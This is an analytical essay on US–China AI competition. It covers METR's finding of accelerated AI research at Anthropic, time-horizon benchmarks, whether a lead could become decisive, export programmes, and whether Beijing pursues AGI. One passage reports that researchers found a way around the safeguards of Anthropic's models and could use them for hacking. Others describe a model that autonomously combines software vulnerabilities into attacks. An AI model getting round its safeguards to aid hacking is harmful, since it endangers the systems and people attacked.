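Suppose the leading country is six months ahead and AI doubles its pace of research. After a year it has made two years of progress at the old rate, while a follower still working at that rate has made one, so the gap has grown from six months of old-rate progress to 18. If the follower gets the same boost when it reaches the level where the leader started, it stays six calendar months behind, but twice as much progress now fits into those six months. The difference in what the two countries' models can do can therefore grow even when the lag in months stays constant.

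The best evidence that this has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR concluded capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and observed no bottleneck that would stop it from continuing.

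The assessment covers one company, and outsiders can't check much of it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public case relies heavily on a capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that the underlying pace had not changed, but the acceleration becomes clear when the index includes models Anthropic uses internally. Comparisons of public American and Chinese models could therefore understate the American lead, unless Chinese labs are also holding back their best work.

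Cotra (2026) goes further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, and thinks Anthropic has already reached "dramatic acceleration", which the company's safety policy defines as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts.

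The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, moved its forecasts earlier five days after METR's assessment appeared. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. By this they mean, roughly, that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. Before the update, even the member with the earliest forecast had given only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

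To get there, they took METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration and estimated that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance by November. They then compared several methods. The group's main model, restricted to runs that match the new estimate, gives a median date of February 2027, while extrapolating from staff reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. The methods share much of their evidence, so their rough agreement is weaker support than it looks. The forecast covers research inside a leading lab, not how long China would take to catch up or when a hospital would use the results.

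Tom Davidson, who also studies how AI could speed up AI research, accepts the shorter timelines but is less sure that progress will keep accelerating. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) says that better models have added much more research labour than Davidson had expected. That labour has sped up progress even though the growth of computing power has not accelerated, which is evidence against some economists' view that a lack of compute would prevent any large gain. But experiments need chips, and a shortage could still slow research later. Some of the recent progress also came from advances that were easier to make than before. Davidson thinks the evidence "could go either way" on whether progress would keep accelerating after full automation, but expects progress to become two to three times faster in any case.

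A chip shortage would slow research in both countries, but more in the country with fewer chips, so it would not necessarily help the follower.

Copying is a more serious objection to the idea that a lead would grow. Lifland and colleagues warn that if American labs train a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. Chow (2026) reported in June, in *China races against US for AI's holy grail*, that Chinese developers are also trying to build self-improving AI. These objections apply even if progress is fast. But a thief would still need enough computing power to run many copies of the stolen model, so a lead in chips could remain an advantage even after a model is stolen.

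### What time horizons measure

METR published a broader measure of pace two weeks after the Anthropic assessment. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that an AI agent has an estimated 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the estimate comes from having skilled people and AI agents attempt the same tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

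Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the length of tasks AI models can handle is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. At that doubling rate, a country with a 12-month lead would have models that could handle tasks about ten times as long as its rival's could. A 24-month lead would make them about a hundred times as long, and a three-month lead less than twice as long. This helps explain why Anthropic wants a lead of a year or more and why its critics see little value in a lead of a few months.

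An agent with a 27-hour horizon cannot necessarily replace an employee for 27 hours, because the tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. The people who set the human times also knew as little about the project as a new hire would. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and it expects horizons to differ greatly between kinds of work. The November report added tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

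The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A tenfold gap in time horizon between two countries' models could therefore reflect a larger or smaller difference in ability, depending on how long the horizons are.

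AI agents look less capable in companies' own data on day-to-day work. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, found that when its staff give its agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents finish 46% of them, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such data with what METR's chart would predict for similar models. The predicted horizon, meaning the length of task a model can finish 80% of the time, is 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also says OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

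Naam's comparison is a good reason not to read benchmark horizons as working hours, but it is weak evidence about Anthropic, which has not published data of the same quality. Agents that finish nearly half of such tasks can already save researchers a lot of time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, says the company has built an automated "research intern" and aims for an automated researcher by March 2028. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than its counts of code and experiments, because research has many other potential bottlenecks. People at OpenAI still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

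### From a lead to a decisive advantage

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to prevail over all rivals. To gain one, a country with better models would have to turn its lead in AI into military or economic strength before anyone caught up.

Cyberattack is the most immediate route. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into an attack without human help. Using it, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. Anthropic also expects frontier models to improve autonomous targeting and help coordinate drone swarms. It expects them to speed up research in semiconductors, biotechnology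 and materials too, so that a lead in AI becomes a lead in other technologies.

Alvin Graylin, who has spent 35 years in the technology business in China and the United States, disputes nearly every step of this argument. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay for the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, he argues that AI has no finish line and that rivals will copy any breakthrough. He points out that America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years.

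The nuclear example supports only part of this. It shows that a determined rival can catch up, and that the United States did not use its monopoly to impose its will on the Soviet Union. But that monopoly lasted four years, at least twice the lead that Anthropic hopes for. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, a four-year lead would cover more than 13 doublings. Bombs also did not help design better bombs. Anthropic itself denies that there is a finish line, so the disagreement is over how much a country can do with a lead of a year or two.

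Graylin's evidence on copying is more recent. Unauthorised people reportedly gained access to Mythos, and new benchmarks showed OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 performing about as well in cybersecurity. The second example shows how briefly a single lab can keep a capability to itself, but it is weak evidence about China because both companies are American.

Slow institutions are another obstacle. According to Graylin, the American military can take more than 12 months to certify a model for its most sensitive work, and reports suggest that it planned recent operations against Iran with a Claude model that was 20 months old. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of Ding's ChinAI newsletter that responds to Anthropic's paper, makes a similar point about electricity, which took decades to transform armed forces and mattered most in communications, transport and logistics,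 not in spectacular new weapons. Ding also doubts that AI helps cyberattackers more than defenders, and notes that the work with Mythos found many of Firefox's systems already fairly secure.

The point about institutions holds only if they stay slow. A government that thought it was about to lose could cut its approval process to weeks, and a cyber agency needs far less new equipment than an army does. Graylin adds that Chinese agencies face fewer delays in testing. If so, slow American institutions weaken the case that a technical lead protects the United States, but they don't mean a Chinese lead would be harmless.

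Two other replies would hold even if progress were very fast. Graylin argues that a temporary lead would have to be used quickly, in an all-out first strike, and that the response would be devastating for both countries. This would be true unless the lead were large enough to disable the rival's nuclear forces. Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, asks in *The Race to What?* (2026) why the United States should expect to control an AI strong enough to outweigh manufacturing, energy, alliances and everything else that makes countries powerful. That question becomes harder to answer as arguments for decisive advantage assume more capable AI.

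Graylin also compares the contest to a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but either can catch a hare alone. The stag is superintelligence, which America is chasing by itself, and the hares are the practical applications that China is collecting. The comparison assumes that no country can reach superintelligence alone, which believers in a decisive advantage dispute.

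### Whether better models spread faster

Anthropic calls capability a primary driver of adoption. If that is right, the country that leads at the frontier may also lead in diffusion, and there is less need to choose between the two priorities.

A firm that wants to use AI has to connect it to its software, check its output and change who does what. A more capable agent could do some of this itself by reading the manuals, writing the connecting code, testing its own work and explaining the new process to the staff. In Ding's theory, every firm that adopts a new technology needs competent engineers to make it work. Lifland and colleagues think AI may outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If it does, it could fill that role, and a country could have as many such engineers as its chips could run.

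This changes the worked example from the discussion of diffusion, in which the first country's better model saved 6 hours out of 100 and the second country's weaker model, used on 50 tasks, saved 10. Now let the first country's model improve while the second country stands still. In the last two columns, workers also use the model on ten more tasks for every ten-point improvement:

| Time saved per task | Hours saved if use stays at 20 tasks | Tasks if use rises with capability | Hours saved if use rises |
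|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 20 | 6 |
| 40% | 8 | 30 | 12 |
| 50% | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| 60% | 12 | 50 | 30 |

If use stays fixed, the first country has to get past 50% to overtake. If use rises with capability, it overtakes at 40%.

Copying could reverse the result again. Suppose the second country gets the 40% model a year later and uses it on the same 50 tasks as before. It then saves 20 hours, so the first country needs a model better than 50% by then to stay ahead. The first country has to keep renewing its lead for as long as the second is better at putting models to use.

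Ding replies that people still have to reorganise how they work even when AI builds AI. His example in ChinAI is an OpenAI project to build a software product without anyone writing code by hand. For a time, the three engineers spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI output. Their main job became designing the environment in which agents worked, setting the agents' goals and building ways to monitor them. Ding argues that if three engineers at a leading AI company had to change this much, an entire economy or army will need a long time to adapt.

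That is plausible for agents that need this kind of supervision, but a later model might clean up its own work. The objection depends on models' judgement improving slowly, and the weak results METR found on judgement tasks give the objection some support. Other delays have little to do with how capable the model is. A hospital may have to wait for a regulator to approve an AI system, and a factory still has to buy machines.

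Ding also rejects the assumption in Anthropic's second scenario that China would win on adoption if its models were nearly as good as American ones. Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate, even though China has strong domestic providers. If Ding is right, the United States could do well with only a small lead in models, because its firms would use them better.

### Time for safety and a say over the rules

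Anthropic's last argument is that a large lead could make AI safer. If Chinese labs are close behind, American companies may release models before testing them properly, and governments may hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic says a lead of a year or more would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules and give Washington more leverage to get Beijing to cooperate on safety.

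However, the leader has to use that time for safety. On the day METR published its assessment, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before, even though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown. A lead over China also doesn't reduce competition among American labs. Graylin cites data from Cursor, a coding tool that lets users choose between models, showing that the most popular model changed almost every month in 2025. A company that could lose its customers within a month has reason to hurry even if China is two years behind.

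Like Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues expect very fast progress, but their priorities differ. They do not think companies are on course to make a superhuman AI researcher safe, and they want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

Ding is not convinced that a large American lead produces safer results. The newsletter cites a theoretical paper by Armstrong and colleagues in which, when teams keep their progress private, adding more teams makes a race more dangerous at low levels of capability but safer at high ones. Ding also warns that tighter chip controls would make cooperation with China harder. Both objections can hold even if AI advances quickly.

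Anthropic argues that the political system in which the most advanced AI appears will shape the norms for its use everywhere, and that frontier AI would make repression by the Chinese Communist Party easier and more thorough. The second claim is easier to defend, since China already uses AI for surveillance and censorship. It is less clear that other countries would adopt the norms of whoever has the best model. *Diffuse and Democratize* (Masoud, 2026), an essay by a student fellow at Georgetown University's Denny Center, cites research on a "Beijing Effect", in which many developing countries want Chinese-built networks and cloud services for their own reasons and pick up Chinese ways of governing data along with them. This suggests that countries adopt the standards that come with the systems they buy. Anthropic's second scenario allows for this too, with cheap and "good enough" Chinese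 AI winning markets even though American models are better.

### Speed and copying

Masoud argues that the right strategy depends on how fast AI advances and how easily others can copy it. The essay covers two combinations. If progress is fast and copying is easy, extra compute brings a temporary advantage at best, and the country that integrates AI most effectively gains most. If progress is slower and bottlenecks persist, control of chips and data centres becomes crucial. Masoud leaves out the combination that matters most for the frontier argument, in which progress is fast and copying is hard. Adding it, and the remaining one, gives four cases:

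| | Copying is easy | Copying is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | Leads are brief and integration matters most | A lead can grow before rivals respond |
| Slow progress | Everyone has similar models and decades to use them | Control of chips and data centres matters most |

Ding's expectation that AI will take decades to transform economies and armies depends on slow progress, at least outside the labs. So does Graylin's argument about military certification. The objection that rivals will copy or steal what the leader has built applies at any speed of progress, as long as they can do so before the leader uses its advantage. Anthropic expects fast progress, and its proposals on chips and distillation are meant to make copying hard.

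If progress is fast and copying is hard, those replies are much weaker. The leading country would still face the threat of nuclear retaliation, and it still might not be able to control what it had built.

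## Whether the American plan puts the frontier first

In July 2025 the White House more or less set out to have America lead at the frontier while leaving the work to private companies, so the label "frontier-focused" may fit American AI as a whole much better than it fits the Action Plan. Federal agencies' actions since then are better evidence of the government's priorities than the plan's wording. By December 2026 the agencies had put most of their visible effort into chips, data centres and sales abroad, and much less into helping Americans use AI.

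### Signs of a frontier strategy

The plan's talk of dominance is weak evidence by itself that it puts the frontier first. The White House described the goal as having the largest AI ecosystem, which includes customers as well as models.

The infrastructure pillar is stronger evidence. One of the three orders Trump signed with the plan directs agencies to find large data-centre projects and support them financially. Projects qualify if they need more than 100 megawatts of power or have $500 million from their main sponsor, according to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing paper for a congressional hearing. Cloud providers and frontier labs need data centres that large, while a hospital or an insurance company can run its own AI without one.

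Still, data centres serve both strategies. The chips used to train a model can later run models for customers, and wider use of AI requires more computing power.

The chip controls are aimed more clearly at the frontier. In November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, a rule that restricts chip exports to foreign data centres that rent out large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other "countries of concern". It aims to stop those companies from training advanced models on American chips. The bureau exempted commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people, because it does not consider them the same kind of threat. A Chinese retailer can therefore still rent American chips to recommend products, but a Chinese lab will find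 it much harder to rent them to catch up with OpenAI. The exemption would be odd if Washington's main fear were that AI would make the whole Chinese economy more productive.

Trump has also spoken as if AI were a single contest. Lim and Wen (2026), in *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world*, quote him saying on September 13 that "whoever wins AI, wins". He had just heard the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI call for slower development, and he suggested that slowing down would help China.

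### Signs of a diffusion strategy

The White House also called for a "try-first" culture across American industry. In Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* (2025), Ivan Lopez says he thinks this goes too far in medicine. Lopez cites a review which found that only 5% of studies of large language models used data from real patient care. A model that does well on one dataset can fail in another hospital, so Lopez wants health systems to run trials on their own data first. This criticism that the government is pushing adoption too hard suggests that the plan is not only about the frontier.

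The plan's proposals on worker training, open-weight models and the armed forces support both the spread of AI and American leadership at the frontier. For example, some of the training is for people who will use AI, and some is for people who will build data centres.

The largest diffusion measure is the export programme, which aims to get other countries to adopt American AI. Culbreth (2026), in *The Need for Consumer-Focused Domestic AI Diffusion*, complains that Washington usually means this by diffusion. Culbreth, a student fellow at Georgetown University's Denny Center, wants subsidies and tax credits for companies that build AI into everyday products, as well as public services such as an AI assistant for filing taxes. Many Americans know AI mainly as a threat to their jobs or as a noisy data centre nearby, and Culbreth thinks useful services would let them judge it more fairly.

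The complaint is serious if Ding is right about how countries gain from new technology. As with Airbnb's use of Qwen, most of the productivity gain goes to the country that uses the model, so exports don't help American hospitals and small factories get better at using AI.

### Companies' goals and the government's

The pursuit of AGI comes from companies and their investors. No federal agency asked OpenAI to set its target of building an automated researcher by March 2028. The Action Plan, which never mentions AGI, would help such a project mostly by speeding up permits, expanding the power supply and keeping chips from its Chinese competitors.

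Trump has since tried to rename AI "super intelligence", which has made the government's language confusing. Officials have adopted the term, usually shortened to "SI". The Bureau of Industry and Security now regulates "SI semiconductors", and the Commerce Department promotes exports of "SI" that include ordinary business software. In federal documents from late 2026, the term usually just means AI, so its use doesn't show that the government has adopted the labs' goal of building something far beyond human ability.

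The same applies to the Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump announced on October 4, 2026. Newsday's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal AI task force* (2026) reports that it will coordinate federal efforts to keep America in the lead. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the federal personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and is supposed to consult consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies.

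Trump did not specify what powers the force would have or what it would do first (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). Its strategy is hard to infer from its list of members. An intelligence chief in charge could mean a focus on security, while the personnel director would be a natural choice for getting civil servants to use AI.

Trump has mostly left AI companies to regulate themselves. The week before he announced the task force, he said company executives had signed a voluntary accord on how they would develop AI. In November he was less dismissive of the risks but did not change this approach. Early that month he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On November 19, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful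 management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

The government has nevertheless intervened at the frontier, once very forcefully. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, the order reportedly followed a warning from another American company that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards and could use them for hacking. The order applied even to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models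 off for everyone.

Two weeks later, the department let certain trusted partners use Mythos without a licence. By November, Anthropic was again offering a Fable model to the public. Mayer Brown considers it unprecedented to require a licence for every foreign person on these grounds, whatever their country or purpose.

A government that only wanted its labs to advance as fast as possible would not have done this. Officials seem to agree with advocates of the frontier that the best models are strategically important, but they concluded from this that access might have to be restricted. They could still move closer to the companies. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) mentions reports that Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic will soon become official "AI national champions".

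### Where the money and staff went

Congress took stock of the plan on January 14, 2026, when a House Science subcommittee called Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, as its only witness. The committee's briefing paper lists what agencies had done in the plan's first six months. Much of it involves the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds a large share of American academic research. The NSF had:

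- offered up to $100 million for a network of laboratories that scientists can operate remotely with the help of AI;
- announced an operations centre for the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers and teachers access to computing power and data;
- promised $75 million for open AI models for science, which the Allen Institute for AI will build with another $77 million from Nvidia;
- opened applications for a national AI competition for students and teachers.

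Most of these measures support research. The $152 million for open models is the clearest sign that the government acted on that part of the plan, but the leading companies spend far more on their own models, and the intended users are scientists. The briefing paper also describes regulatory sandboxes, the plan's main proposal for speeding up adoption by businesses, but mentions no steps towards setting one up.

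The NSF also had fewer resources. In the Brookings collection, Raj Korpan said the administration had cancelled more than 1,600 active NSF grants by July 2025 and was withholding billions of dollars that Congress had approved. Stephanie Pell doubted that agencies could recruit leading AI researchers after the administration had purged so many federal workers. Ding similarly objected that the administration was damaging the universities that diffusion depends on.

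Staff shortages have affected exports too. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of the dueling US and Chinese AI action plans* warned in 2025 that the State Department was about to lose people who knew the international bodies where the plan calls for countering China. IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reported that officials had described a similar problem with the export programme, saying the Commerce and State departments had too few people for their growing commercial work.

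The government appears to be making some use of AI. Culbreth cites a tax firm's report that AI agents helped the Internal Revenue Service collect 12% more from enforcement in 2026 with a quarter fewer staff. It is unclear how much of the increase came from AI. Graylin noted that in the armed forces, approval alone can take more than a year for the most sensitive work.

Domestic adoption has therefore received less federal support than the plan's opening pages suggested, so the United States has no real counterpart to the pressure AI+ puts on Chinese officials. Americans aren't necessarily slow to adopt AI, though, since businesses can buy it without help from Washington.

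### The American export programme

The American AI Exports Program, now the American SI Exports Program, has advanced further than most of the plan's other diffusion measures. It began with an executive order on the day the plan came out. Companies form consortia and put together packages that cover every layer: hardware, data, models, security and applications. American diplomats then offer these packages to foreign buyers as a "menu". Chosen packages get help from senior officials dealing with foreign governments, faster export control reviews and priority when applying for federal financing.

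By July 2026, the Commerce Department had received 78 applications, three times as many as it expected. "This is a race America has to win," said David Fogel, a Commerce official. On November 16, the department named the first 33 consortia. Salesforce, an American business software company, leads one of them, offering AI agents that use both its own models and other companies' and run on American cloud infrastructure. The department is also setting up a centre that the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) calls the "primary national gateway" for such exports.

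Washington also makes deals with individual governments. In November it agreed to let Qatar have tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced American chips, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026).

The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* supports the programme, arguing that American standards for developing and using AI will spread along with the technology and that production for export creates jobs at home. It also calls for consistent security rules so that chips and cloud services don't end up helping China.

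Critics mostly accept the aim of the AI exports programme but doubt that it will change who buys what. CNAS (2025) advised the government to spend public money only on strategically important exports that the market would not deliver by itself. Six months later, in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) found that officials had named no target markets and might approve deals that companies would have made anyway.

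Winter-Levy and Tawil admit that this is hard to avoid. A deal that needs government support is more likely to lack a sound business case. The countries where American help could make a difference are also those where China is a credible alternative, and their governments usually want to avoid depending on either side. Winter-Levy and Tawil suggest backing deals with serious customers in such "swing states", for uses that would be difficult to move to another supplier later.

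Cameron Kerry raised a different problem in the Brookings collection. Countries that worry about their technological independence know they need some American technology but want to choose which parts to buy. A complete American package makes that harder. The Commerce Department has partly answered this objection. Since November 30, companies have been able to apply for support for single deals without offering the full package.

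The government's security rules complicate its effort to sell American AI abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wants the whole world to adopt American technology for legitimate commercial purposes. But the rule requires new licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will divert them. American companies are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. An Indonesian firm may now find it easier to rent computing power from an American cloud provider than to buy its own chips. This benefits the American provider but is a problem for a government that wants to own its infrastructure.

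### China's rival offer

China competes for the same customers with cheap models and help in using them:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models | Mostly closed; customers use them through the developer's servers | Mostly open-weight; customers can download, adapt and run them |
| Infrastructure | Advanced chips and cloud services | Huawei's ready-made "AI in a Box" systems |
| Government help | Diplomatic support, faster export reviews, access to federal financing | Financial incentives, training and technical expertise |
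| International grouping | Pax Silica, a coalition to secure supplies of chips, AI and critical minerals | World AI Cooperation Organisation, based in Shanghai |

The two governments' offers overlap more than they appear to in the table. Kenton Thibaut of the Atlantic Council says China has long combined technology, finance and diplomacy, and sees the American package as a belated attempt to compete with that. China's Foreign Ministry began a programme in 2024 to share open-weight models, expertise and digital infrastructure with developing countries. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping opened the Shanghai AI conference for the first time, as China launched its new cooperation organisation and repeated its promise to provide AI as a public good.

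This message appeals to governments that see the American plan as a bid for market dominance. According to Iria Puyosa of the Atlantic Council, it appeals less to digital rights groups in Africa and Latin America, which worry that Chinese-influenced data rules would help their own governments with surveillance and repression.

Price is China's simplest advantage. *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) compares Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Kimi costs about $1.71 per million tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process, and GPT-5.5 costs about $11.25. A ministry that used a billion tokens a month would pay roughly $1,700 for Kimi and $11,250 for GPT-5.5. The difference could be smaller if Kimi needs more tokens or more attempts to do the same job. Both companies have since released newer models. Moonshot's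 Kimi K3 rivals leading American systems on several benchmarks, so customers may give up less quality than before by choosing the cheaper product.

Chinese models also passed American ones in monthly and total downloads earlier in 2026, according to Osaji. Alibaba's Qwen had become the most widely adopted open-weight family by October 2025. The American venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz estimates that up to 80% of developers using open-weight tools build on Chinese models.

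These figures show that China leads in open-weight models, but not that most of the world's AI use runs on Chinese technology. Customers can't download the closed models that American companies mostly sell, so even heavy use of them would add nothing to the American count. Download counts also don't measure how much each copy is used. One copy might sit unused on a student's laptop while another answers questions for a bank's millions of customers.

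The popularity of Chinese open-weight models doesn't automatically give Beijing power over their users either. Once a company has downloaded Qwen, Alibaba can't switch that copy off or raise its price. In June, by contrast, an American order cut off Anthropic's foreign customers from its best models overnight. Users' independence from the developer makes open-weight models attractive, but it also limits China's leverage. To gain more, China would have to get users to rely on things they can't simply copy, such as Huawei's hardware, Chinese cloud services, or technical support and training.

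Customers can also combine Chinese and American products. A company in Qatar could run Kimi, a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot, on the American chips Qatar's government has just arranged to buy. Moonshot would gain a user and Nvidia would make a sale, but neither Washington nor Beijing would control the whole system.

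## Whether Beijing is trying to build AGI

America's leading AI companies say they want to build AGI, and Washington mostly lets them pursue it. The heads of several Chinese companies talk about AGI just as openly, but the Chinese government's leaders have said very little about it. Analysts have drawn opposite conclusions from the same few official texts about whether Beijing is trying to build AGI, partly because they disagree on how to translate one Chinese term.

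### Three answers

Many analysts think China isn't racing to AGI. *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, a September 2025 essay in The Wire China, calls the story of a race "powerful, yet misleading" and contrasts Beijing's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. Rinehart (2025), in the AEI article *China’s AI Strategy*, takes up a question that Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University put to a CNAS panel. Krejsa asked why America's lead in AI had not done more damage to relations, since Xi Jinping ought to find even a slight lead almost intolerable if he believed what American labs say about AI transforming the economy. Rinehart answers that Chinese policymakers care far more about getting AI into use soon than about AGI.

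In *Inside China's mind on AI*, VandeHei (2026) gives a recent version of this view, in which Beijing wants AI everywhere in the economy as long as officials can monitor and steer it. But VandeHei also says both governments believe that the country with the most powerful AI will set global standards and win economically and militarily. If Beijing does believe this, it has good reason to care about the frontier.

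Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, takes the opposite view in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025), calling AGI a top-priority project of the Communist Party. He argues that general intelligence has been a research target since 2017, that local governments began AGI programmes in 2020, and that the AI+ Opinions tied the goal to national targets in 2025. In his account, Beijing sees no need to choose between spreading AI and pursuing breakthroughs, because wide use brings the Party growth and legitimacy, while breakthroughs give it a technology that no foreign government can withhold.

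In its reply to Schmidt and Shanahan, CSET also thinks China is pursuing both, but it doesn't rank AGI as highly as Johnson does. It argues only that China has not reduced its state-sponsored work on AGI. It adds that China is trying several technical routes, including large models like DeepSeek's, brain-inspired AI, systems that link computers to human brains, and "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in the physical world through robots and other machines.

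If the embodied route to AGI works, China will have less need to choose between applications and AGI, because a warehouse robot, for example, would be both an application and a source of training data. Supporters of this route think the physical world offers a machine limitless data and keeps its ideas tied to reality, and that machines can share what they learn. CSET names several leading Chinese scientists who consider it the most likely way to reach an early form of AGI. But robot programmes are weak evidence that Beijing is pursuing AGI, because by this reasoning almost any of them would count as work on AGI, even if its managers only wanted to automate a warehouse.

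### One term, two meanings

The Chinese term for AGI is 通用人工智能. The last four characters mean artificial intelligence, and the first two, 通用, mean general or general-purpose. Officials also use 通用 in 通用大模型, a general-purpose large model. AI Safety in China's newsletter article *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) says the whole term could equally be translated as "artificial general intelligence" or "general artificial intelligence", and doesn't necessarily have the connotations of "AGI". Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology, makes a similar point in DigiChina's collection of specialist comments, *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). American definitions of AGI usually compare it with human intelligence, whereas the Chinese term can mean just that a system has many uses.

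Chinese writers often use 通用人工智能 in this everyday sense. In June 2024, China Electronics News (2024) wrote that AI had already entered the stage of 通用人工智能, "represented by large models". CCID (2025), a state research institute for the electronics industry, measured the growth of the 通用人工智能 industry by the market for large language models. If officials mean the same thing, they are promising to support a kind of product that Chinese companies already sell.

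Others clearly mean more by 通用人工智能. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, uses the term for a system with human-level general cognitive abilities. In January 2026, People's Daily (2026) published *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence"), a conversation in which one of its commentators and the AI researcher Zeng Yi discussed the term alongside superintelligence.

The most important early case is from 2023, when the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, called for the development of 通用人工智能 a few months after ChatGPT came out. China's top leaders had not used the term before. In early 2025, ChinaTalk staged a debate about what they meant between an imaginary Believer, who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a Skeptic. The Skeptic's best evidence is an article that the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, published a couple of months after the Politburo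 meeting. Party media often explain new policy language this way. The article distinguished general AI from specialised AI, which can do only one kind of task, and said general AI was still at an early stage.

The article supports the Skeptic less than it first appears to. Kyle Chan's newsletter post *Does China care about AGI?* (Chan, 2026) quotes it at greater length, also as evidence for the modest meaning. The article's example is a system that combines text, images and speech and draws on what it has learned to handle a new task, which sounds like today's multimodal models. But the article also calls general AI "strong AI" and says it can generalise as a person does. The author seems to have meant something between a good chatbot and the AGI that American labs describe.

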